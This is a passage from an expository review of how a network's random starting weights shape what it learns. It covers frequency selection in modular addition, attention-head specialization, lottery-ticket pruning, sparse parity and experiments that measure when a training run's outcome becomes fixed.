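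*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from modular addition to all finite groups. A finite group is a finite set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them, such as the permutations of five objects. Irreducible representations, the building blocks that Chughtai and colleagues found in networks trained on such groups, take the place of frequencies. From random starting weights, each neuron settles on one of these blocks with probability one. Where the order of combination doesn't matter, as in addition, the neuron almost surely settles on the block that is dominant at the start, and every block is equally likely to start out dominant. This proof also uses squaring.

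No such guarantee is possible with ReLU. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) describes starting weights from which a lone ReLU neuron never settles on a frequency. The neuron has separate input weights for a and b, and only one pair of inputs, 0 and 0, gives it a positive total. Its output weight for the right answer to that sum is lower than the others, so training reduces the total until it reaches zero. The neuron then outputs zero for every input, receives no gradient and never changes again. Its weights contain all the frequencies in equal amounts, or one eleventh each for p = 23. From other starting weights, the neuron stays active but only memorizes the answer to that one sum.

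Memana proves that these failures have a nonzero probability when the starting weights are random, which refutes the claim that a neuron always settles. But they are very rare at p = 23. For only one pair to give a positive total, at least 22 independent totals must all be negative, and each has an even chance of being negative. Even allowing for all 529 choices of the active pair, the probability is below 1 in 7,000. Other starting points might also fail, but ignoring Memana's examples would barely reduce a forecast's accuracy.

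It is less clear what determines which frequencies larger and more ordinary networks use. In the survey *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem the question of which representations training selects and how their distribution over seeds depends on network width and weight decay.

### Changing the strength of a frequency by hand

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested experimentally whether the starting weights affect which frequencies a network keeps, before anyone had derived the growth equations. Their networks added two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, so there were 29 frequencies. Each network represented every number by an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values, and two layers of 100 neurons computed the answer from the embeddings of a and b. After training, only three to five frequencies remained strong in the embeddings,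 and the others had decayed almost to zero. These frequencies belong to embeddings that the whole network shares, whereas He and colleagues look at the frequencies inside each neuron.

Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, the squared size of its Fourier component in the starting embeddings. They drew 10 sets of starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other layers' starting weights and the training examples every time. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

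Although this relation is strong, the signal may predict the outcome of a single run less well. A survival rate averages over many runs, which smooths out the effects of the other starting weights and the data. Those effects were substantial, since the same starting embeddings could lead to different surviving frequencies. Ding and colleagues say that a frequency with a large initial signal does not always survive, which is why they worked with rates.

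They also took the Fourier transform of a set of starting embeddings, made one frequency larger or smaller, transformed back and trained the network as usual. A frequency raised far above the average survived in nearly every run, and one reduced far below it rarely did. This shows that a frequency's starting strength affects whether it survives. The overall size of the weights probably doesn't explain the result, because one frequency out of 29 carries only about 3% of the total signal, so removing it barely changes the size of the embeddings.

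In a more artificial version, Ding and colleagues built embeddings in which two frequencies had substantial signals and the rest had a signal of one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when its signal was closer to the stronger one's. But in some runs, the network brought back frequencies that had started with almost no signal, even though two strong ones were available.

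Some frequencies came back even after Ding and colleagues removed them completely. They trained a network normally, then restarted it with only its strongest final frequency left in the embeddings. The new run ended with four frequencies, so at least three had come back from zero. When they kept the two strongest final frequencies, the network used only those two and learned faster than the original had. With one or two randomly chosen frequencies, it had trouble learning and ended with at least three.

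Under the growth equations, these revivals could not happen, because a frequency with no magnitude in either layer cannot grow. The revivals therefore show that the frequencies in Ding and colleagues' network do influence one another, probably through the layers above the embeddings, which start with random weights of ordinary size and contain every frequency. They also show that the starting embeddings don't fully determine which frequencies the network uses. The network needs several to do the task well, and if the embeddings supply too few usable ones, more develop during training. The experiment doesn't show whether the two former winners succeeded because of their strength or because of some other advantage, since frequencies that win tend to have started strong.

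Ding and colleagues found that the change in a frequency's signal over the first few training steps also helped predict whether the frequency would survive. Weight decay was shrinking nearly all the signals by then, but those of the eventual survivors shrank less. How closely a frequency's part of the starting embeddings resembled a circle did not clearly help predict survival, even though the finished network uses circles.

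They then combined the starting signal with the change at step 4 in a linear classifier, which separates the surviving frequencies from the rest with a straight line. It was right 83.8% of the time. The paper does not give the base rate, but if five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency dies is right 83% of the time. If three survive, it is right 90% of the time. Unless the classifier was trained and scored on a more balanced selection of frequencies, it is little or no better than a rule that ignores the starting weights. The case for Ding and colleagues' predictor therefore rests on the survival rates and the interventions.

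Ding and colleagues fitted linear equations in which the growth of each frequency's signal depends on all the others. The equations reproduced the first 1,000 steps of training well, and some pairs of frequencies appeared to help each other while other pairs competed. But the coefficients were fitted to the same run they describe, so they can forecast a run with a new seed only if they turn out to be the same in every run.

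### Which level of outcome the starting weights predict

In Ding and colleagues' networks, the starting weights help predict which variant a network learns, meaning which few frequencies it uses. The number of frequencies depends more on the setup. It rose with embedding size and the modulus p, and fell as weight decay increased from zero. With no weight decay, the network kept every frequency and failed on new sums.

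He and colleagues' network uses all 11 frequencies in every run, so the same kind of prediction covers only which neurons take each frequency. Each frequency has about 46 of the 512 neurons, so the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. In a much narrower network, the choices of individual neurons would matter more. If 10 neurons each picked one of 11 frequencies independently and at random, any given frequency would be missing in 39% of runs. The neurons' choices would then determine which frequencies the network uses, and therefore which variant of the mechanism it learns.

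The wide network also behaves almost identically whichever neuron takes which frequency, so two seeds can give every neuron quite different weights and still produce the same pattern of scores. On its own, a neuron gives scores distorted by extra waves that depend on its phase. These waves cancel when the phases of the neurons at each frequency are evenly spread. He and colleagues show that, for a + b modulo p, the logits are then p/2 − 1 for the right answer, p/4 − 1 for the answers 2a and 2b, and −1 for all the rest, up to a common scale. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer 14 gets 10.5, the wrong answers 10 and 18 get 4.75, and every other answer gets −1.

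Neither paper predicts which type of algorithm a network will learn. Both assume that the network will use circles and waves, and predict which ones. Starting weights might also influence whether a network learns something closer to the Clock or to the Pizza, but measuring the strength and alignment of individual frequencies does not show whether they do.

### When attention heads separate

Attention heads raise a similar problem, since the heads in a layer have the same structure but must come to do different jobs. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed mathematically how this happens in a simplified attention layer. The layer receives a sequence of tokens. Every token contains noise, and one also carries a signal made from a few hidden directions, which are the same in every sequence. The layer averages the outputs of several heads,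 which have to pick out the token with the signal.

Like neurons that start with identical weights, attention heads that are equally aligned with the hidden directions stay that way. They can separate only if their starting weights differ or random batches of training examples introduce differences. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions per token, the heads first moved together towards the average signal at around time 1 and began to separate only at around time 10. Their initial differences are tiny and take time to grow, so the delay before they separate increases with the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

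The exact moment of separation varied between runs. Sagitova and colleagues could match their theoretical curves to a simulation only by starting from the initial alignments of its heads, but with those few numbers the agreement was very good. As in modular addition, a short summary of the starting weights replaces the complete list. Both results depend on the researchers knowing in advance what to measure. Sagitova and colleagues chose the hidden directions themselves, whereas nobody has a list of the directions that a language model's heads will eventually follow.

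The starting weights determine the moment of separation more simply than they determine the final arrangement. By chance, too many heads may begin to follow one side of a direction. Sagitova and colleagues found that some of these heads later switched sides, leaving the heads evenly divided. Predicting where a particular head will end up only from which way it first moves would therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

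Heads also need enough training data to learn different features. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied the same kind of layer with a fixed number of training sequences. In their model, heads begin to follow different hidden directions only above a critical amount of data, and weaker directions require more. Below that amount, when training only weakly limits the size of the weights, heads can still diverge, but only by fitting chance patterns in the training examples. Different attention patterns, such as those Bali and colleagues found between seeds, therefore do not by themselves show that the heads have learned different features.

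Catteau and colleagues saw a similar threshold in a small version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained it from scratch five times on each of several dataset sizes. Attention heads that link words according to grammar, such as a verb to its object, emerged sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. Whether any head takes on such a role can therefore depend on the amount of training text, but a researcher who wants to know which head will do so has to look at the starting weights and early training.

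## What lottery tickets reveal about starting weights

For most tasks, unlike modular addition, researchers don't know in advance what to measure in the starting weights. They can instead train a network, find which weights it relies on, and check whether those weights had an advantage from the start. Frankle and Carbin did this with small image classifiers in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018).

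The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network with random starting weights contains a much smaller part, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone to the same accuracy as the whole network without taking more training steps.

### How to find a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin's procedure is simple but expensive:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
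3. Prune the network by removing the 20% of weights closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train again, and repeat from step 3 until the network is small enough.

The mask is the list of remaining weights. Each round keeps 80% of the weights left from the previous round, so about 10.7% (0.8¹⁰) remain after ten rounds. Finding that mask takes ten complete training runs, and training the ticket takes an eleventh.

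Frankle and Carbin tried this on LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. Tickets with about 21% of the weights reached their lowest loss on held-out examples 38% earlier than the full network. Accuracy was highest in tickets with 13.5% of the weights, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level in tickets with 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights.

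"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested whether the starting weights mattered by keeping the connections left after pruning and giving them new random weights. LeNet then began to lose accuracy with 21.1% of its weights remaining, compared with 2.9% when it kept its original starting weights. With 21% remaining, the original weights also learned 2.5 times as fast as the new ones. They moved further during training than the pruned weights did, so their advantage did not come from starting close to their final values.

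This control shows that the mask and the starting weights work well together. It doesn't show that the starting weights were unusually good, because the mask came from a run that began with the same weights. New random weights would presumably have their own ticket, with a different mask. Frankle and Carbin consistently found tickets in these small networks, so having one does not distinguish one seed from another.

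After mild pruning, the original starting weights may give no advantage. Liu and colleagues removed up to 80% of the weights of VGG-19, a larger image classifier, and matched its original accuracy by training the remaining network from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this result but found that the original weights did much better than new random ones after heavier pruning.

They also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding a well-initialized subnetwork and training it, though they did not test this.

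### Why larger networks needed a later starting point

The procedure failed on larger image classifiers at their usual learning rates. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights, reset those weights to their initial values, and retrained it. The pruned network was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one. Choosing which weights to keep at random, or giving the kept weights new random starting values, worked just as well.

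Rewinding the weights to a slightly later step solved the problem. For ResNet-20, step 500 of 63,000 was late enough, a little over one pass through the training images. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, had to be rewound to a point about 5% of the way through training. At these points the tickets also became stable, meaning copies trained with different data orders ended in the same low-loss region.

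In these larger networks, the starting weights and the mask are therefore not enough, and the ticket also needs the changes that training makes to the weights in the first few hundred steps. The starting weights may still matter, since the weights at step 500 depend on them, but a researcher looking for a predictor in a large network should probably measure the weights after a short period of training as well as at step 0. The learning rate matters too, because tickets in ResNet-20 worked from step 0 when Frankle and colleagues lowered it or raised it gradually at the start.

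### What changes in the first few hundred steps

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) examined what those steps add. One possibility was that only the signs of the weights matter. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) had found that small tickets could train well from new random weights as long as each weight kept its original sign.

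This did not hold for ResNet-20. When Frankle, Schwab and Morcos combined the weights' signs from step 500 with their sizes from step 0, the ticket did no better than one rewound to step 0. The reverse combination, with sizes from step 500 and signs from step 0, did substantially better. Signs became more important later, and by step 2,000 the two combinations performed about equally well, though neither matched a ticket with both signs and sizes from that step.

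They also shuffled the ticket's weights within each layer at step 500. Shuffling assigns the same values to different connections, so each layer's average and spread stay the same. The ticket lost all the benefit of the first 500 steps. Shuffling the starting weights would only produce another typical set, because they are independent random draws. By step 500, the weights have become strongly interdependent, and their overall distribution no longer explains why they are useful.

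Some of the damage comes from how far shuffling moves the weights. Across all the changes that Frankle, Schwab and Morcos made at step 500, larger disturbances tended to go with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.67). But the ticket kept some of its advantage when they added random noise half as large as the typical starting weight, so the exact values aren't essential, and a coarser summary of the weights at step 500 might still work as a predictor. Nobody has yet found such a summary for ResNet-20 comparable to the strength and alignment of a frequency in modular addition.

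The early changes depend on the training images more than on their labels. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos roughly reproduced the benefit by first training the network to recognize how far an image had been rotated, which requires no labels, but this took about 32 times as long. Training on random labels did not help.

According to *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), Gadhikar and Burkholz found in 2024 that rewinding can fail because it discards the weight signs a network has learned, which a heavily pruned network struggles to relearn. These signs come from training, so they do not help predict the outcome from the starting weights.

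### How much of a ticket is hindsight

The main weakness of a winning ticket as a predictor is that the procedure identifies it only after training the network to the end.

In an experiment on modular addition, how well a ticket generalized depended on when in training its mask was made. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network to add modulo 67. The network first memorized its training sums and learned to answer new ones only much later. The researchers made masks at various times during training and applied each to the starting weights. Masks from before epoch 25,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) produced tickets that never fully generalized to new sums. Later masks produced tickets that learned the new sums almost as soon as the training sums.

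The starting weights were the same each time, so the difference must come from what the network had learned by the time the researchers made the mask. Minegishi and colleagues also tested full networks with equally small weights, and networks pruned to the same size by other methods. Neither kind generalized faster, so the benefit came from which weights the mask kept.

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied what information a mask contains. Every possible network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask fixes some weights at zero, which confines training to a flat slice of that space. With three weights, for example, fixing one leaves a plane. They found that when pruning succeeds, the slice passes through the region of good solutions that the network reached in the previous round, and retraining leads back to that region.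 When pruning goes too far, the slice appears to miss it. The mask therefore contains information about a solution that training has already found.

A mask is also tied to the positions of particular neurons. The same function can end up in different neurons in different runs, so a mask from one run will remove the wrong weights in another. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trained two full networks from different starting weights and matched their neurons by how similarly they responded to the training images. They then rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second, which consistently gave higher accuracy than using the original mask. Part of the failure of masks on new random weights therefore comes from the different order of the neurons, rather than from the new weights being worse. But even the rearranged mask did not work well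 from step 0, and making it required training both networks to the end.

### Attempts to choose the mask before training

If a measurable property of the starting weights identified the winning ticket, a researcher could find the ticket without training the network first. Several methods attempt this. One, SNIP, runs training examples through the untrained network and multiplies each weight by its gradient. It keeps the weights with the largest products, because removing them should change the loss most.

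Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared SNIP with two similar methods, GraSP and SynFlow, and with keeping the largest starting weights. On ResNet-18, SNIP could remove 89.3% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning and 96.5% for pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the four methods could remove more weights than random pruning without losing accuracy.

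They then shuffled each mask within its layers, and the networks performed as well as before or better. Drawing new starting weights didn't hurt performance either. The methods had therefore found roughly what fraction of the weights to keep in each layer, but not which weights. Those fractions apply to any seed, so they cannot explain why different seeds lead to different outcomes.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) introduces a method that searches for a whole mask near the start of training instead of scoring each weight separately. The method outperforms older scoring methods at every level of pruning, and has a clear advantage over rewound tickets when very few weights remain. It makes better masks easier to find with little compute, but each mask is still a long list of weights, and the search doesn't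 reveal a simple property that they share.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that identifying tickets before training is still impractical. It also quotes Frankle saying that he no longer recommends lottery tickets as a research area.

### Subnetworks that work without any training

Some subnetworks perform well with their random starting weights unchanged. Zhou and colleagues found masks that gave untrained networks 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a stronger result by Ramanujan and colleagues, who found a subnetwork of a large untrained network that matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet.

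Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that such subnetworks exist in large enough random networks. For any target ReLU network with weights of limited size, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that gives nearly the same output for every input.

A simplified version of the proof deals with one weight at a time. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37 and the random network's candidate weights are drawn evenly between −1 and 1. Each candidate has a 1 in 100 chance of being within 0.01 of the target. With 500 candidates, the chance that at least one is close enough is over 99%, and the mask can remove the others. Malach and colleagues' bound on the required width was large, but Pensia and colleagues later showed that the extra width only needs to grow with the logarithm of the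 target's size.

In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) kept every connection and gave each one a few fixed random values. An algorithm scored the values, used the highest-scoring one for each connection, and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss. LeNet reached 97.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. Two values for each of 266,000 connections allow 2²⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ different networks, a number with about 80,000 digits. With so many networks, some good ones probably exist even if they are extremely rare.

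These results make it harder to explain a trained network by pointing to a subnetwork that was there at the start. The theorem applies to every target network whose weights are limited in size, so a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that adds modulo 23 with frequencies 3, 5 and 8, another that uses frequencies 1, 7 and 10, and others that get every sum wrong. Because nearly every seed gives a network that contains all of these, the presence of one cannot explain why training led to it rather than to another.

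Although the weights in these experiments are untrained, finding a good subnetwork also requires a search that uses the training data, just as ordinary training does. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork in every case, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models also contain many small sets of weights that are sufficient for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A random selection reliably works if it includes enough weights. Because these models are already trained, the finding does not apply directly to random initialization, but it is further evidence against a single privileged ticket.

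### Lucky neurons in a parity task

Starting weights can give individual neurons an advantage that researchers can identify before training. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied sparse parity, which they describe in terms of switches and a light. Suppose there are 50 switches and five of them control the light. Flipping any one of the five always changes the light, while the other 45 do nothing. A network sees the switches and has to predict whether the light is on. Knowing only four of the five doesn't help, because the fifth can always reverse the answer.

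In one version, each neuron starts with connections to two randomly chosen switches and can acquire others during training. Edelman and colleagues call a neuron good if both of its initial switches are relevant. Only 10 of the 1,225 possible pairs meet this condition, so each neuron has a 0.8% chance of being good. A network of 100 neurons has a 56% chance of containing at least one good neuron, and a network of 1,000 has a more than 99.9% chance.

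Edelman and colleagues show mathematically, assuming an even number of relevant switches, that good neurons need less data because they only have to find the remaining switches. In about 200,000 training runs, wider networks succeeded more often and could learn from smaller datasets. They interpret width as a parallel search, in which each extra neuron is another chance to start well.

They also ran a lottery ticket experiment with a network of 100 neurons, on a task where five of 50 switches were relevant. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and retrained them on different random data. These five learned quickly, but most groups of five with new random weights did not. A network of 100 neurons contains only 0.8 good neurons on average, so the five they kept probably included some that began with just one relevant switch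 or had another advantage.

A mask depends on how the run ends, but anyone who knows which switches matter can count the good neurons before training. The count helps predict whether the network will learn the task and which neurons it will rely on. It does not predict which of several algorithms the network will use, because the analysis covers only how the neurons find the relevant switches.

### Whether a ticket keeps the same mechanism

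There is some evidence that a ticket's mechanism is closely related to the full network's. Adnan and colleagues cite a finding by Evci and colleagues that a ticket effectively relearns the pruned solution its mask came from.

Researchers disagree about whether the ticket and the full network end in the same low-loss region. Paul and colleagues found a path without a rise in error between each successful ticket and the next, but possibly not between the full network and the smallest ticket. Adnan and colleagues argue that the apparent rise in error between those two networks occurs because averaging them shrinks the variation in their neurons' activity. When they corrected for this, the rise stayed small. Ending in the same region would suggest, but not prove, that the two networks use similar mechanisms.

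Minegishi and colleagues found periodic patterns in the weights of tickets that generalized in modular addition. These tickets therefore seem to learn the same broad type of algorithm as full networks. To show that a ticket also learns the same variant, researchers would need to compare its frequencies with those of the full network it came from.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, made a more detailed comparison on a logic task. The network receives true-or-false inputs and must answer yes if all four inputs in any of several groups are true. A neuron can detect a group by having positive weights for all four inputs. Neurons that count against a yes usually have one positive and three negative weights for a group. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns of four signs "codes" and can read them directly from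 the trained network after accounting for an initial layer that mixes the inputs.

They trained networks with 32 neurons, removed half the weights in the main layer, and retrained the remaining weights from their starting values. The table compares these tickets with networks that had the same number of weights removed at random.

| | Full network | Ticket | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.1% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
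| Full network's codes recovered on the same neuron | – | 53% | 20% |
| Final codes with at most one wrong sign at the start | 59% | 69% | 55% |

The tickets nearly matched the full network's accuracy but had only about half of its codes on the same neurons. Some of the missing codes had moved to other neurons, so Bebchuk and Shavit found more of them when they counted a code on any neuron. A ticket therefore preserves the network's codes better than their placement, but it preserves neither completely.

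The last row of the table partly reflects hindsight, because removing weights changes the codes at the start. In one example, applying the final mask to the starting weights gave 85.6% accuracy before any retraining. In the full network, which avoids this problem, 59% of the places that ended up with a code had at most one wrong sign at the start, compared with 39% of all places. Places that start close to a code are therefore more likely to end up with one, but many never do.

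One reason is that several codes can compete for the same neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit found that promising codes were more likely to disappear from neurons that already had many others nearby. They built predictors from how close each place was to a code and how it moved early in training. These predictors identified the emerging codes earlier than the sizes of the weights did, although large weights became a good indicator later in training.

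## How to find when a run's outcome becomes fixed

Before searching the starting weights for a predictor, researchers need to know how much those weights determine the outcome. The data order might determine it instead, or the outcome might stay open until halfway through training, in which case nothing measured at step 0 could predict it. Researchers can find out by training networks on every combination of several sets of starting weights and several data orders, or by copying a partly trained network and training the copies separately to the end.

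### Crossing starting weights with data orders

Suppose a researcher draws three sets of starting weights and three data orders, trains a network on each of the nine combinations, and labels each result A or B:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | A | A | A |
| Weights 2 | B | B | B |
| Weights 3 | A | A | A |

Every row is uniform, so the starting weights decide the outcome and the data order makes no difference. If the columns were uniform instead, the data order would decide it. If neither were uniform, the outcome would depend on the combination of weights and data order or on some uncontrolled noise. Running each combination twice would help to separate these possibilities, since an effect of the combination would repeat.

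An early example is the work of Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They took a version of BERT with 340 million weights and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a specific task. Only the last layer, with 2,048 weights, started from random values. They crossed 25 sets of these values with 25 data orders on three small tasks, and 15 with 15 on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 runs. (Researchers have since done a ten-by-ten crossing for pretraining.)

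The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, where a perfect score is 1. The second row is the average spread among runs with the same starting weights, and the third is the average spread among runs with the same data order.

| | Paraphrase | Entailment | Grammar | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| Same starting weights | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
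| Same data order | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation. This is roughly right, but on the small tasks neither contributes much alone. On the paraphrase task, fixing the starting weights removes only about 10% of the variance (the squared standard deviation), and fixing the data order removes about 6%. Most of the variation must come from how the two combine or from other noise, such as dropout, but with one run per combination, we can't tell which.

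Dodge and colleagues also found that some sets of starting weights were better than others. The difference between the best and worst sets was statistically significant on every task. This test is too lenient, because the best and worst of 25 sets will usually look different even if all the sets are equally good. The rankings across tasks are stronger evidence. One set came first on two of the small tasks, second on the other small task, and third on the sentiment task. If the rankings were random, the chance that any set would reach the top two on all three small tasks and the top three on the sentiment task would be about 1 in 650.

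These results are about scores, not mechanisms. On the small tasks, part of the spread comes from some runs that failed, doing little better than always giving the most common answer. The same grid would work for mechanisms if each cell held a label such as "frequencies 3, 5 and 8" instead of a score.

### How small a change is enough

Another approach is to vary one source of randomness at a time and hold the others fixed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* did this by training 100 copies of a small image classifier for each source. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.23 when only the random image alterations varied, and 0.22 when only the hardware's rounding noise varied. Varying all four together gave 0.26, compared with the 0.47 or so expected if each source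 added its own independent share.

The effects of different sources of variation don't add together, because any difference between two runs, however small, grows to about the same size. Summers and Dinneen showed this by changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two passes and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but they had become different networks. Across 100 such runs, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs with entirely different starting weights.

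The effect requires at least one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). In a network without one, the altered run stayed extremely close to the original throughout training, and none of its final answers changed.

This limits what a one-at-a-time experiment can show. If changing only the data order changes the outcome, the network may have learned something different from the new order, or the change may just have disturbed the run. Control runs with a tiny change to one weight would help to distinguish these explanations. If their outcomes vary as much as those of the runs with new data orders, there is no reason to think that the content of the order mattered.

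Networks trained with identical data order from starting weights that matched to nine decimal places disagreed on about as many images as networks with unrelated starting weights. No practical summary of the starting weights could therefore predict much about which images a given run of this classifier would get wrong. Coarser outcomes, such as which frequencies survive in Ding and colleagues' networks for modular addition, can be more predictable.

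### The branching experiment

Crossing shows whether the starting weights matter, but not when the outcome becomes fixed. For that, researchers use a branching experiment:

1. Train one network, the parent, to step t and save its weights, along with any running averages the optimizer keeps.
2. Make two or more copies.
3. Give each copy a different data order, or slightly perturb its weights.
4. Train all the copies to the end.
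5. Compare the finished networks, then repeat with other values of t.

If the copies all reach the same outcome, it was already fixed at step t, at least against that kind of disturbance; otherwise, it was still open. Branching at step 0 with new data orders is the same as filling in one row of the crossing table.

Frankle and colleagues introduced this design to study image classifiers and also applied it to rewound lottery tickets. They trained each copy with a different data order and different random image alterations. To compare two finished networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured the error along the way. Halfway along, each weight is the average of its values in the two networks.

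The usual version of this measure now uses the loss and is called the loss barrier. For finished weights A and B with loss L, it is

max over α from 0 to 1 of [L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)].

The first term is the loss at a point on the line, and the other two subtract the average of the losses at the line's ends, weighted by how close the point is to each. If A has a loss of 0.1, B has a loss of 0.3 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.2, the barrier is at least 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. People also combine trained networks by averaging their weights, which works badly when there is a barrier between the networks. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of such methods, defines the barrier in its introduction to the subject.

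Frankle and colleagues treated copies as linearly connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points along the line. They called a network stable from the step at which its copies first met this condition:

| Network | Task | Stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Step 0 |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | Step 2,000 (3%) |
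| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

Except in LeNet, copies made at step 0 had such a high barrier that networks partway between them did no better than guessing.

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, but this does not explain why they are more stable. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by restarting the learning rate schedule at the branching point and giving every copy a full-length training run. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

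### Removing all other noise

In the original design, the copies receive different noise at every remaining step. This resembles ordinary training, but it can't show how large a disturbance has to be to change the outcome, or whether it matters only at one moment. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead trained both copies with the same data order and image alterations, used deterministic arithmetic, and disturbed one copy once, at step t. Without that disturbance, the two copies ended up identical.

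They disturbed the weights in two ways. One added random noise distributed like the starting weights. The other moved the weights along the gradient from an extra batch of training examples, as an additional training step would. They measured the size of each disturbance relative to the size of the starting weights as a whole.

In a version of ResNet-20 trained on small photographs, disturbing the weights by 0.01% at step 0 produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied disturbances of this scale to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights. Changing a single weight still produced a barrier, even though the change was well below ordinary hardware noise.

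This sensitivity fell quickly. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, only the largest disturbances, at 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. At the start, the network had been sensitive to a change in one weight, and a disturbance of 0.01% had been enough; by halfway, it tolerated disturbances a hundred times larger. Its resistance also kept increasing after ordinary training noise stopped mattering, which the original design could not have detected.

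The direction of the disturbance mattered less at step 0, when random noise and an extra gradient both produced high barriers. Later, the network was more robust to random noise than to an equally large move along a gradient. A researcher who tests only one kind of disturbance could therefore conclude that the outcome is fixed when another kind would still change it.

Several training settings changed the sensitivity. Warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Extending it from 2% to 20% of training made the network more stable. So did replacing ResNet-20 with a wider network that had fewer layers. Kwok and colleagues changed width and depth together to keep the number of weights similar, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Combining this network with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but disturbing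 the network at step 0 still produced barriers. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix describe them in opposite ways.

Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually far more stable than those that start from random ones, but more pretraining does not always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copies from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on mathematics problems. A vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as those of one without it.

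The researchers speculate that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Lower stability did not mean worse performance. On one of the two BERT tasks, fine-tuning the last checkpoint gave 91% accuracy, compared with 84% for the first.

### Different weights with the same mechanism

Two copies of a network in a branching experiment can end up with very different weights and still compute their answers in the same way. Treating any difference in weights as a difference in mechanism is therefore the most serious mistake in interpreting the results.

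The distance between two networks' weights can wrongly suggest that they learned different solutions. Kwok and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on photographs in 100 classes, made copies and fine-tuned them on photographs in 10 classes. The distance between the finished copies was about 40, whether the disturbance had been 0.001% or 1% of the size of the starting weights. In both cases, the loss barrier was zero to two decimal places, meaning that every network on the line between the copies worked about equally well.

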